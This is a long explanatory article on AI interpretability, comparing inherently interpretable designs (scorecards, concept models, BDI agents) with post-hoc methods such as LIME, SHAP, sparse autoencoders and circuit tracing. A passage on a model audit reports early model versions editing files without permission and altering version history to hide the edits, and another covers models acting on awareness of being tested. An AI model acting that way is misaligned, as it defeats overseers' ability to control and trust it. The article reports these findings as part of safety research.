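# AI architectures whose reasons can be inspected by construction

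## What makes an AI's reasons inspectable by construction

An AI system is inspectable by construction when it is built to compute every decision from a reason structure, an explicit and readable object such as a set of beliefs and goals, a formal plan, a layer of named concepts or a written argument. It is more common to train a neural network for accuracy alone and then use a separate method to produce an account of its decisions, called a post-hoc explanation. Both approaches serve someone outside the system who needs to know why it made a decision, such as a borrower who was refused a loan, or an overseer who checks decisions and can correct or stop them.

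### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes on a new number. A training algorithm sets the weights by measuring the error in the network's answer to an example, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this over an enormous number of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The lists of numbers passed between layers are the network's hidden states.

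A language model is a neural network trained on text. Most language models read a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one, repeating this step to write whole passages. At each position, the model computes a hidden state that summarises the token and its context, and a final step turns this state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

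Anyone with the files can print every weight and hidden state of an ordinary neural network, but the model is still opaque because few of those numbers stand for anything a person would recognise as a reason. Most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs, and each connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of training as a "dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

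### Two ways to refuse a loan

Lending is a good test case because a rule dating back to 1976 requires American lenders to state the principal reasons when they refuse an applicant. The regulator's official interpretation is that these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read this as a legal requirement that the explanation match the model.

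Suppose one bank trains a neural network on past loans to estimate each applicant's probability of default, and refuses anyone above a cut-off. The network gives no reasons for its estimates, so the bank runs a second program to find some. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed one such program, which Shanklin and colleagues critique. The program starts from the profile of an applicant the bank would approve and switches factors such as credit history, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. It does this in every possible order and averages how far each switch moves the score. The factors with the largest averages become the reasons in the refusal letter.

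Another bank uses a scorecard, which can produce a score only by awarding points for a few named factors (such as income, length of credit history, missed payments and a flag for outstanding debt) and adding them up. The bank then compares the total with a pass mark. The reasons in its letter are terms in that sum. Real systems of this sort can be more complex. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) presents a loan model that resembles a small two-layer neural network, except that every node in its first layer is a meaningful subscale and a reader can follow each nonlinear step.

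A clerk at the bank with the network can cross a reason out of the second program's output without changing the applicant's score, but changing the points for the debt flag at the bank with the scorecard changes the score, because it is calculated only from the scorecard's points. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling a method intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

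Some systems are hard to place on either side of that line. Hybrid designs keep the named factors but add a side channel through which other information can reach the answer. Gao and colleagues still count these as intrinsic, although the explanation matches the computation less closely. OpenAI has trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. A researcher can then cut the network down to a tiny circuit that, for example, picks the right closing quotation mark in Python code. This sparsity makes the model easier to analyze, but someone still has to do the analysis because the model contains no explicit structure of reasons to read.

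### Testing a reason by predicting with it

An explanation can be easy to read and still misstate how a model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasons.

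People can test an explanation by using it to predict how the model's output will change. Reading it is not enough, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation that way would not need it. Suppose an applicant scores 4.1 at a bank with a pass mark of 4.6. According to the explanation, removing the debt flag would raise the score by 0.8, to 4.9, and the bank would approve. The bank deletes the flag and reruns the model, but the score rises by only 0.3, to 4.4, so the explanation overstated the flag's effect by 0.5. If the applicant trusted the explanation, paid off the debt and applied again, the bank would still refuse.

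A deliberate change of this kind is an intervention, and faithfulness in this sense is the degree to which the results of interventions match predictions based on the stated reason. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) points out that rerunning the model on the edited input gives its actual decision, while many explanation methods only estimate what the decision would be.

One edit proves little, so researchers average over many. A measure known as explanation infidelity, one of eight that Shanklin and colleagues compare, takes

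infidelity = mean over edits of (predicted change − observed change)²

and the debt flag would contribute 0.25 to that mean. Other measures ask different things of the same explanation, and they can disagree. Imagine a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse, an applicant with both, and an explanation that names one. Keep only the named factor and the penalty stays, so the factor looks sufficient. Delete only the named factor and the penalty also stays, so the factor looks irrelevant.

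Shanklin and colleagues find a related problem in the Wells Fargo method. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter limited to two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The shares divide the total accurately but are a poor guide to which correction would help most. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on what it claims, which has to be settled before testing it. This problem doesn't arise with a plain sum like the scorecard, where each factor's share equals the amount by which removing it changes the total.

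### Five conditions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) lists five conditions that a training procedure must ensure before its models count as inherently interpretable. A good result on a sample of edits is not enough. The paper's basic unit is the concept, which it defines as a variable that takes part in computing the output, paired with a human-readable description of what the variable represents. In a loan model, this could be the number the model uses for debt, together with the label "outstanding debt".

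Three of the conditions are causal and concern the variable. Nativeness means that the variable is part of the computation that produces the output. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a fact such as indebtedness off a network's hidden states, offers no such assurance; it shows that the information is present and leaves open whether the model uses it. Agreement is the prediction test written as a bound. For every intervention in a stated family,

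|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the tolerance. The explanation of the debt flag would pass only with a tolerance of 0.5 or more. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the edits. If every application in the training data had its debt field filled in, a form with a blank there is unlike anything the network has processed, and the new score may reflect that oddity and nothing about debt. Guide Labs deals with this by masking parts of the text during training, which makes a masked position an ordinary input.

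The remaining two conditions are semantic and concern the description. Interpretation means that the label is accurate. Suppose the number labelled "outstanding debt" also carries information about the applicant's neighbourhood, a fault known as concept leakage. Every numerical prediction may still come out right while the label misleads. Coverage means that the named variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and that the model reports the rest openly:

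output score = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

A loan model could output 4.1, with 0.4 from named factors and 3.7 from the residual. These would add up exactly, but the named factors would explain little of the output.

The causal and semantic conditions need different evidence. In a model that adds up concept contributions, nativeness and perfect agreement (ξ = 0) follow from the algebra. The algebra cannot show that a concept's label is right, so Guide Labs also studied whether people recognise its concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example was attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words it draws on. Some researchers had treated attention as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on that. The Guide Labs list is also not the only proposed definition.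 In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued that existing definitions did not tell designers what to build, and offered their own.

A model that meets all five conditions is only partly transparent. Madsen and colleagues promise a "targeted guarantee" for specified questions. For Steerling-8B, the language model they built on this plan, the guarantee covers three questions: which parts of the input mattered, which concepts contributed to the output, and which training texts the model represents as similar to the output. This similarity does not establish that those texts caused the output. The guarantee does not extend to individual neurons.

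### Where each design keeps its reasons

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its reasons as explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it has committed to, each with a plan). *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes how sensor readings update the beliefs, the beliefs help generate desires, a filter turns achievable desires into intentions, and the plan for an intention determines the next action. Perception is usually the opaque part. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) places a separate module between the sensors and the agent to turn raw data into logical statements. If that module is a neural network, an engineer can see that a robot believed a corridor was clear, but not why it formed that belief.

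In a neurosymbolic planner, the reasons are a formal description of the problem and the plan that solves it. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a language model translates a request into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for the available actions, their requirements and effects, and the goal. A symbolic planner then searches for a sequence of actions that a program can verify. The translation step remains opaque, and it can introduce errors. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language, and found occasional failures due to ambiguity. If the translated goal is wrong, the planner can still return a valid plan for that goal.

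The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts values for human-named concepts, and the second part computes the answer from those values, which serve as the inspectable reasons. The step from raw input to concept values remains opaque. A doctor might see that an X-ray model put "fluid in the lung" at 0.9, and how much this added to the diagnosis, but not what in the image produced the 0.9. Hybrid versions also have an opaque side channel that carries information to the answer without passing through the concepts.

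Language models can also decide from a structured rationale. A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, makes it write its reasons in a fixed form, such as claims with arguments for and against them, and a later step must use that text to decide. Readers still can't see why the model wrote those claims and left out others. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how free-form reasoning can mislead. If a question about a triangle whose perimeter is 30 cm includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. The paper sets four criteria for written reasons: each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, the text should leave out nothing critical, and the reasoning should be sound.

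### What remains in dispute

In all four designs, the readable part starts only after an opaque process has turned a scene, a request or a document into symbols or words. This contributes to the dispute over whether the displayed reason actually determines the decision. Defenders argue that it does, because the system calculates the decision from the plan or the concept values. Critics answer that a symbol can determine the decision without meaning what its name suggests, and that side channels and unwritten computation can also affect the outcome.

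Researchers also disagree about how much the structure reduces capability. Gao and colleagues describe a trade-off in strict bottlenecks, which may discard useful information that the concept list does not cover. Madsen and colleagues report only a small penalty that stays constant with scale.

It is unclear whether inspectable reasons help overseers catch errors. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) generated explanations directly from an agent's goals, beliefs and preferences and tested how they affected people's trust and perceived understanding. The explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. The study did not test whether explanations help overseers spot wrong decisions.

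## The case for explaining opaque networks after training

The most capable AI models are opaque networks, so an overseer who needs reasons from one has to extract them after training. Defenders of post-hoc explanation start from this fact. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation method should need only a model's inputs and outputs, because many of the best classifiers at the time were not interpretable and such a method would also work on future classifiers.

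Post-hoc methods also leave the model unchanged, so they do not reduce its accuracy, but they take extra computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues' explainer took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

Finally, these methods can find reasons that no designer thought to name. The designer of a layer of named concepts has to choose the possible reasons in advance. A network trained without such a layer may rely on something nobody would have listed, such as the snow behind an animal, and searching the trained network can reveal it.

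### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explains one prediction at a time. For example, a network might estimate a 58% chance of flu for a patient with a headache and sneezing. LIME splits the input into pieces that a person would recognise, which are symptoms in this case but would be words in a document or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then removes pieces at random and runs the network on each variant. The network might output 30% for the headache alone, 20% for the sneezing alone and 10% for neither.

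Next, LIME fits a plain sum to those outputs, with a constant and one number for each piece. It picks the numbers that minimise

Σ π(z) × (network's output for z − sum's output for z)², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

Here z runs over the variants, D(z) is the distance between a variant and the original input, and σ sets how quickly distant variants stop counting. LIME also caps the number of pieces in the sum so that people can read it. If each removal halves a variant's weight, the best fit for this patient is

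2 + 32 (headache) + 22 (sneezing) = 56

This is 2 points below the network's answer, because the two symptoms together raise its estimate by more than their separate effects combined, and a plain sum cannot include that extra amount.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on posts it had not trained on, but the explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the newsgroup posts, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the worse model. Online workers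 with no background in machine learning were good at picking the better one from the explanations. Others improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion, in three rounds of under four minutes each.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Still, the change was large, and the explanations made people trust a bad model less, which is what an overseer would want.

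### Dividing the credit

LIME's weighting rule is a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked instead what numbers an explanation of this additive kind ought to contain. They set three requirements:

- The numbers add up exactly to the model's output.
- A factor that is missing from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a factor contributes more, or the same, whatever the other factors are, that factor's number does not fall.

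They proved that only one set of numbers meets all three. These are the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The value for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all factors, S is any subset that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only the factors in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two factors, each fraction is one half, and the flu patient's values are

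headache: ½ (30 − 10) + ½ (58 − 20) = 29
sneezing: ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (58 − 30) = 19

Adding the starting value of 10 gives 58, the network's answer. The Wells Fargo program for loan refusals averages over orderings in the same way. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The number of subsets doubles with every added factor, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It also has to estimate f(S), since most models cannot run with inputs missing. It usually fills in the missing inputs with values from other cases, as if the factors were independent.

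### Reading the hidden states

LIME and SHAP can only credit pieces of the input. Other methods look for reasons inside the network, where the obstacle is that a single neuron does several unrelated jobs. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and stores each concept as a direction that cuts across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

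x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the directions, known as features, and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and the sum, plus a penalty λ Σ|zⱼ| that pushes strengths towards zero. The features have no names until after training, when a person or a language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and writes a label for it.

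*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that tries to show how features combine into an answer, which a list of features does not. The researchers first train a readable stand-in for the network's layers of neurons, built from sparse features. For one prompt, they then copy the original's attention pattern and add error terms to correct whatever the stand-in gets wrong, so that its output matches the original's exactly. The patched stand-in is simple enough that they can compute how much each feature adds to each later one by multiplying the feature's strength by the weight of the connection. The result is a graph running from the words of the prompt to the answer. Pruning the graph to about a tenth of its nodes loses a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

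*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, although Texas appears in neither the input nor the output. The "Texas" features then combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. The researchers applied the prediction test for faithfulness to this intermediate step in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

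The same study gives a good example of a reason that nobody had thought to name. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before writing any of the second line. Changing those features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, while changing them elsewhere had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise its rhymes, but they found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

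These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Without the error terms, the best stand-in for a smaller 18-layer model picked the same next word as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in that model, the graph's estimates of influence correlated at 0.72 with the actual effects on other features. But when they made the same change in the patched stand-in and the original, the results agreed reasonably well one layer later and diverged after that. The graphs also didn't explain why attention moves information from one word to another. Anthropic has since added part of that explanation and used it to confirm hypotheses it could not check before. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025)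 announced a free library for tracing other companies' open-weight models, so outsiders can run these tests.

### An audit and a driving model

Developers now use internal features when they audit new models. In 2026 Anthropic published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods involved, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with features labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". In a handful of internal tests, early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and altered the version history to hide the edits. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it did so. The tampering was visible without looking inside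 the model, but the features provided evidence that it was concealment rather than a mistake.

An audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 looked for evidence that the model acted on a belief that it was being tested, a reason it may never put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. This matters because a safety test is informative only if the model would act the same way outside it. But the figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse,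 or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of either. Rerunning the tests with the awareness suppressed would help to answer this.

Automotive engineers have gone further and used features to change what a model does. Many recent driving models are single networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder on one such model, GTRS, which scores thousands of candidate paths for safety, legality and progress. They traced which features influenced which scores. One feature responded to a car close ahead and also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. In a second model, they found that removing the rear camera's image changed nothing inside the network, so the model had learned to ignore it.

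The researchers then switched off three features: one that lowered several scores at once, and two that were closely correlated with it. The model's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593 without retraining. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the score, so the fairer comparison is with the original model's 0.524. Most component scores improved, including those for staying on the drivable area (0.746 to 0.875) and avoiding at-fault collisions (0.918 to 0.972). Progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car became safer partly by driving more cautiously. Motzkus and Bernhard report no run with three randomly chosen features switched off, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on having found the right three.

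*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a different model with a single camera. Turning individual features up or down shifted the model's planned path steadily in one direction, for example towards more braking. Groups of features that tended to activate together also matched the intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was trained without those labels.

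### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

The best-known criticism of this approach is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that if an explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the user cannot tell which cases those are. She recommends building interpretable models from the start, which she says usually does not reduce accuracy.

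She adds that an explanation can mislead even when it closely matches a model's predictions. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions even though the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way when it accused COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, of racial bias. Its journalists fitted a linear model that included race, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS.

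Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded in 2016 that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they aimed only for faithfulness near one input. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that local explanations are tools in their own right, which generate hypotheses about the model that people can test.

This reply seems right as far as it goes. Rudin's argument rules out a short explanation that is correct about everything, but a short claim about one thing can still be correct, such as the claim that replacing Texas with California changes the answer to Sacramento. Guarantees for inherently interpretable models are also limited; Steerling-8B's, for example, covers three kinds of question. How much the remaining errors matter depends on who is asking. An engineer looking for faults can use a lead that is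 wrong one time in ten, since she will check it anyway, but a defendant who gets the wrong reason has no such check.

Rudin's point about race is harder to answer, because it shows that matching a model's outputs is poor evidence about its reasons. In their work on circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues warn that their stand-in model may use different mechanisms from the original even where the outputs match exactly. They treat each graph as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the original.

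### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image according to how much they affect the output. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

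In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this worry. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains the network should change once the network has lost everything it learned. For some popular methods, notably guided backpropagation, the maps barely changed. They mostly showed edges in the photograph, which are there whatever the network does. Simpler maps, based directly on the output's gradient, did change. The result therefore counts against particular methods, and the test gave the field an easy way to screen new ones. Adebayo moved towards building interpretable models and is a co-author of the Guide Labs paper on Steerling-8B.

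### Explainers that disagree

For the flu patient, LIME gave the headache 32 points and SHAP gave it 29, although both explained the same prediction by the same network. With more factors, differences like this can change which reason ranks first. LIME can also explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next, because it works from a random sample of variants. Ribeiro and colleagues described it as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations and argued that users should not overlook them.

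Lundberg and Lee removed part of the problem by working out the weighting that makes LIME's regression return the Shapley values. With that weighting, the two methods agree if they define a missing factor in the same way. That definition is still a choice, and it can matter more than the weighting. In a linear model with independent factors, a factor's SHAP value is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. An income of $40,000 counts against an applicant if the average is $50,000 and in the applicant's favour if the average is $30,000. Both results are correct for the average used, so a refusal letter would need to specify the comparison. Madsen and colleagues add that in language models, common stand-ins for a missing word, such as zeros or random tokens, fail their validity condition because the model wasn't trained to handle them.

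Madsen and colleagues also point out that two models with the same accuracy can produce contradictory explanations for the same input. The explainer may be right about both, since two networks can reach the same decision for different reasons. But the contradiction is a problem for anyone acting on the explanation. An applicant who spends a year fixing the listed problem may find that the bank has since retrained its model and now gives a different reason.

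### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They began with artificial data, building 100-dimensional hidden states from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed the data well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the real features, although how many it finds depends heavily on its design.

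The researchers then turned to real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed random or nearly random. The version that came closest to matching the ordinary autoencoders kept every direction near a random starting point. It scored 0.87 on interpretability, which measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to guess which passages activate it, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90. On picking out a concept such as sentiment with a single feature, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. On causal editing, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. That test checks whether changing features can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French.

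These results are less damaging than they look, because the "near random" baseline could still learn a lot. Each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which is a large change in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Versions with directions fixed at truly random values did worse on some measures, scoring 0.57–0.62 on causal editing, against 0.72–0.74 for full training, and 0.58 on reconstruction, against 0.85. They still matched the trained version at picking out a concept, with 0.70 each, but with more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

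Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They propose the random versions as a standard baseline for new designs to beat. The findings weaken any argument that relies on a feature having a sensible label. They weaken the Dallas result less, because it relies on a specific prediction about the original model's answer. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" in a safety audit needs the same kind of support, namely evidence that suppressing it makes the model manipulate less.

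## The case for agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and plans

The programmer of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent writes down the agent's possible reasons for acting before it runs. The agent's beliefs are statements in a database, its goals are entries in a list, and its plans are short rules that select actions by looking up those beliefs and goals. Anyone with a log of the run can therefore look up why the agent acted as it did, whereas a researcher tracing a neural network has to find its reasons and then test whether she has found the right ones. A checking program can also go through the decisions the agent could make before it makes any of them.

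### From a theory of intention to a programming language

The design began with a theory of human intention in the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman treated intentions as parts of incomplete plans and argued that they play a role that beliefs and desires cannot. Someone who decides on Monday to take Friday's train to Leeds stops comparing trains with flights and starts thinking about how to get to the station. She also turns down a Friday lunch that would clash with the trip. According to a review of his later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks a planner needs a special reason to give up a plan, has to fill in the details when the time comes, and has to keep it consistent with her other plans and her beliefs.

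Bratman then helped turn the theory into a design for machines. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that any real agent has limited time to think. In its design, a major role of the agent's plans is to reduce the reasoning the agent still has to do.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) makes an engineering argument using air traffic control. A system that schedules landings cannot sense the whole wind field at once, so it has to store what it has learned (beliefs). It has several objectives that may conflict (desires). The wind may also change while the system is computing a schedule or while aircraft are flying it. Recomputing after every change is slow, and the new schedule may be out of date before it is ready, but sticking to the old one regardless can fail badly. The system therefore also stores its chosen course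 of action (its intention) and reconsiders it only under stated conditions.

Agents with different kinds of commitment differ in what can overturn their intentions. A blindly committed agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A single-minded agent lets new beliefs overturn an intention, and an open-minded agent also lets new desires overturn one. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff's system, OASIS, was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, and its scheduling agent was single-minded. It kept a landing sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive at its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent did not recalculate. An inspector could use this commitment rule to explain why the system had ignored a change in the wind.

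AgentSpeak, a language that Anand Rao published in 1996, reduced an earlier BDI system to a small logical notation. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives the general form of a plan:

+!goal : condition & condition ← action; action

The agent considers the plan only while it has the goal, and adopts it only if the conditions hold, which usually means it has certain beliefs. It then performs the actions in order. In their practical system, Rao and Georgeff allowed only simple statements about the present as beliefs, with no "or" and no "if", because an agent that had to prove theorems before acting might never act in time. The restriction also makes the beliefs easy to read.

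### One delivery, step by step

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It starts with three beliefs, two goals and three plans:

```
Beliefs:  at(pharmacy)   clear(corridor)   clear(yard)
Goals:    delivered      docked

P1  +!delivered : at(pharmacy) & clear(corridor) ← drive(corridor); hand_over
P2  +!delivered : at(pharmacy) & clear(yard)     ← drive(yard); hand_over
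P3  +!docked    : at(ward)                       ← drive_back; plug_in
```

The designer has also recorded a preference for the corridor, which is shorter.

An interpreter runs the robot by repeating one cycle. It reads the sensors, updates the beliefs and queues each new belief or goal as an event. It takes an event, finds the plans that respond to it, and keeps those whose conditions match the current beliefs. It commits to one of these plans, which becomes an intention, and performs the next action. Then it drops any goal the robot has achieved and any intention that can no longer succeed. If an intention fails and its goal is still unmet, the interpreter looks for another plan. BDI languages differ in the details of this cycle. In this robot, a goal with no usable plan waits.

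| Cycle | Beliefs | Plans that apply | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(pharmacy), clear(corridor), clear(yard) | P1, P2 | Adopt P1: drive(corridor) | A trolley blocks the entrance and the action fails |
| 2 | at(pharmacy), clear(yard) | P2 | Drop P1, adopt P2: drive(yard) | The robot reaches the ward |
| 3 | at(ward), clear(yard) | P3 | Continue P2: hand_over | The robot drops the goal "delivered" |
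| 4 | at(ward), clear(yard), delivered | P3 | Adopt P3: drive_back | The robot reaches the pharmacy |
| 5 | at(pharmacy), clear(yard), delivered | None | Continue P3: plug_in | The robot drops the goal "docked" |

A nurse who sees the robot outside might ask why it crossed the yard. In cycle 2, the robot had the goal of delivering the medicine and believed that it was at the pharmacy and that the yard was clear. P2 applies to that goal under those conditions. The robot didn't take the corridor because it no longer believed that the corridor was clear, so P1 did not apply. Both plans applied in cycle 1, so explaining why the robot tried the corridor first requires the recorded preference as well as its beliefs.

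These answers pass the prediction test for faithfulness. If an engineer puts "clear(corridor)" back into the database before cycle 2 and reruns the program, the robot will choose P1, because the interpreter decides by looking up that statement. The robot would fail again because the trolley would still be there. The log records the true reason for a decision even when that reason is a false belief.

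### Selecting an answer from the log

A real agent may have hundreds of beliefs and several layers of goals, so an explanation has to be selective. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an early approach in which the agent logs all its past beliefs, goals and actions, and when someone asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects the relevant ones. Winikoff and colleagues later developed a general rule for selecting them. They drew on research that found people explain their own choices by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are judgements that one option is better than another.

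The algorithm uses a tree whose branching points are the agent's goals and whose tips are the agent's actions. Some goals require every branch below them, and others require only one. To explain an action, the algorithm collects the goals above it, the conditions that made it possible and the conditions that ruled out other branches. If another branch was possible but the agent did not take it, the algorithm adds a valuing. It leaves out conditions that an earlier step in the plan brought about, so the robot would not give "I was at the ward" as a reason for handing over the medicine.

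In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen, from a shop or from the office of a colleague called Ann. It picks up its own staff card, which it needs for the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

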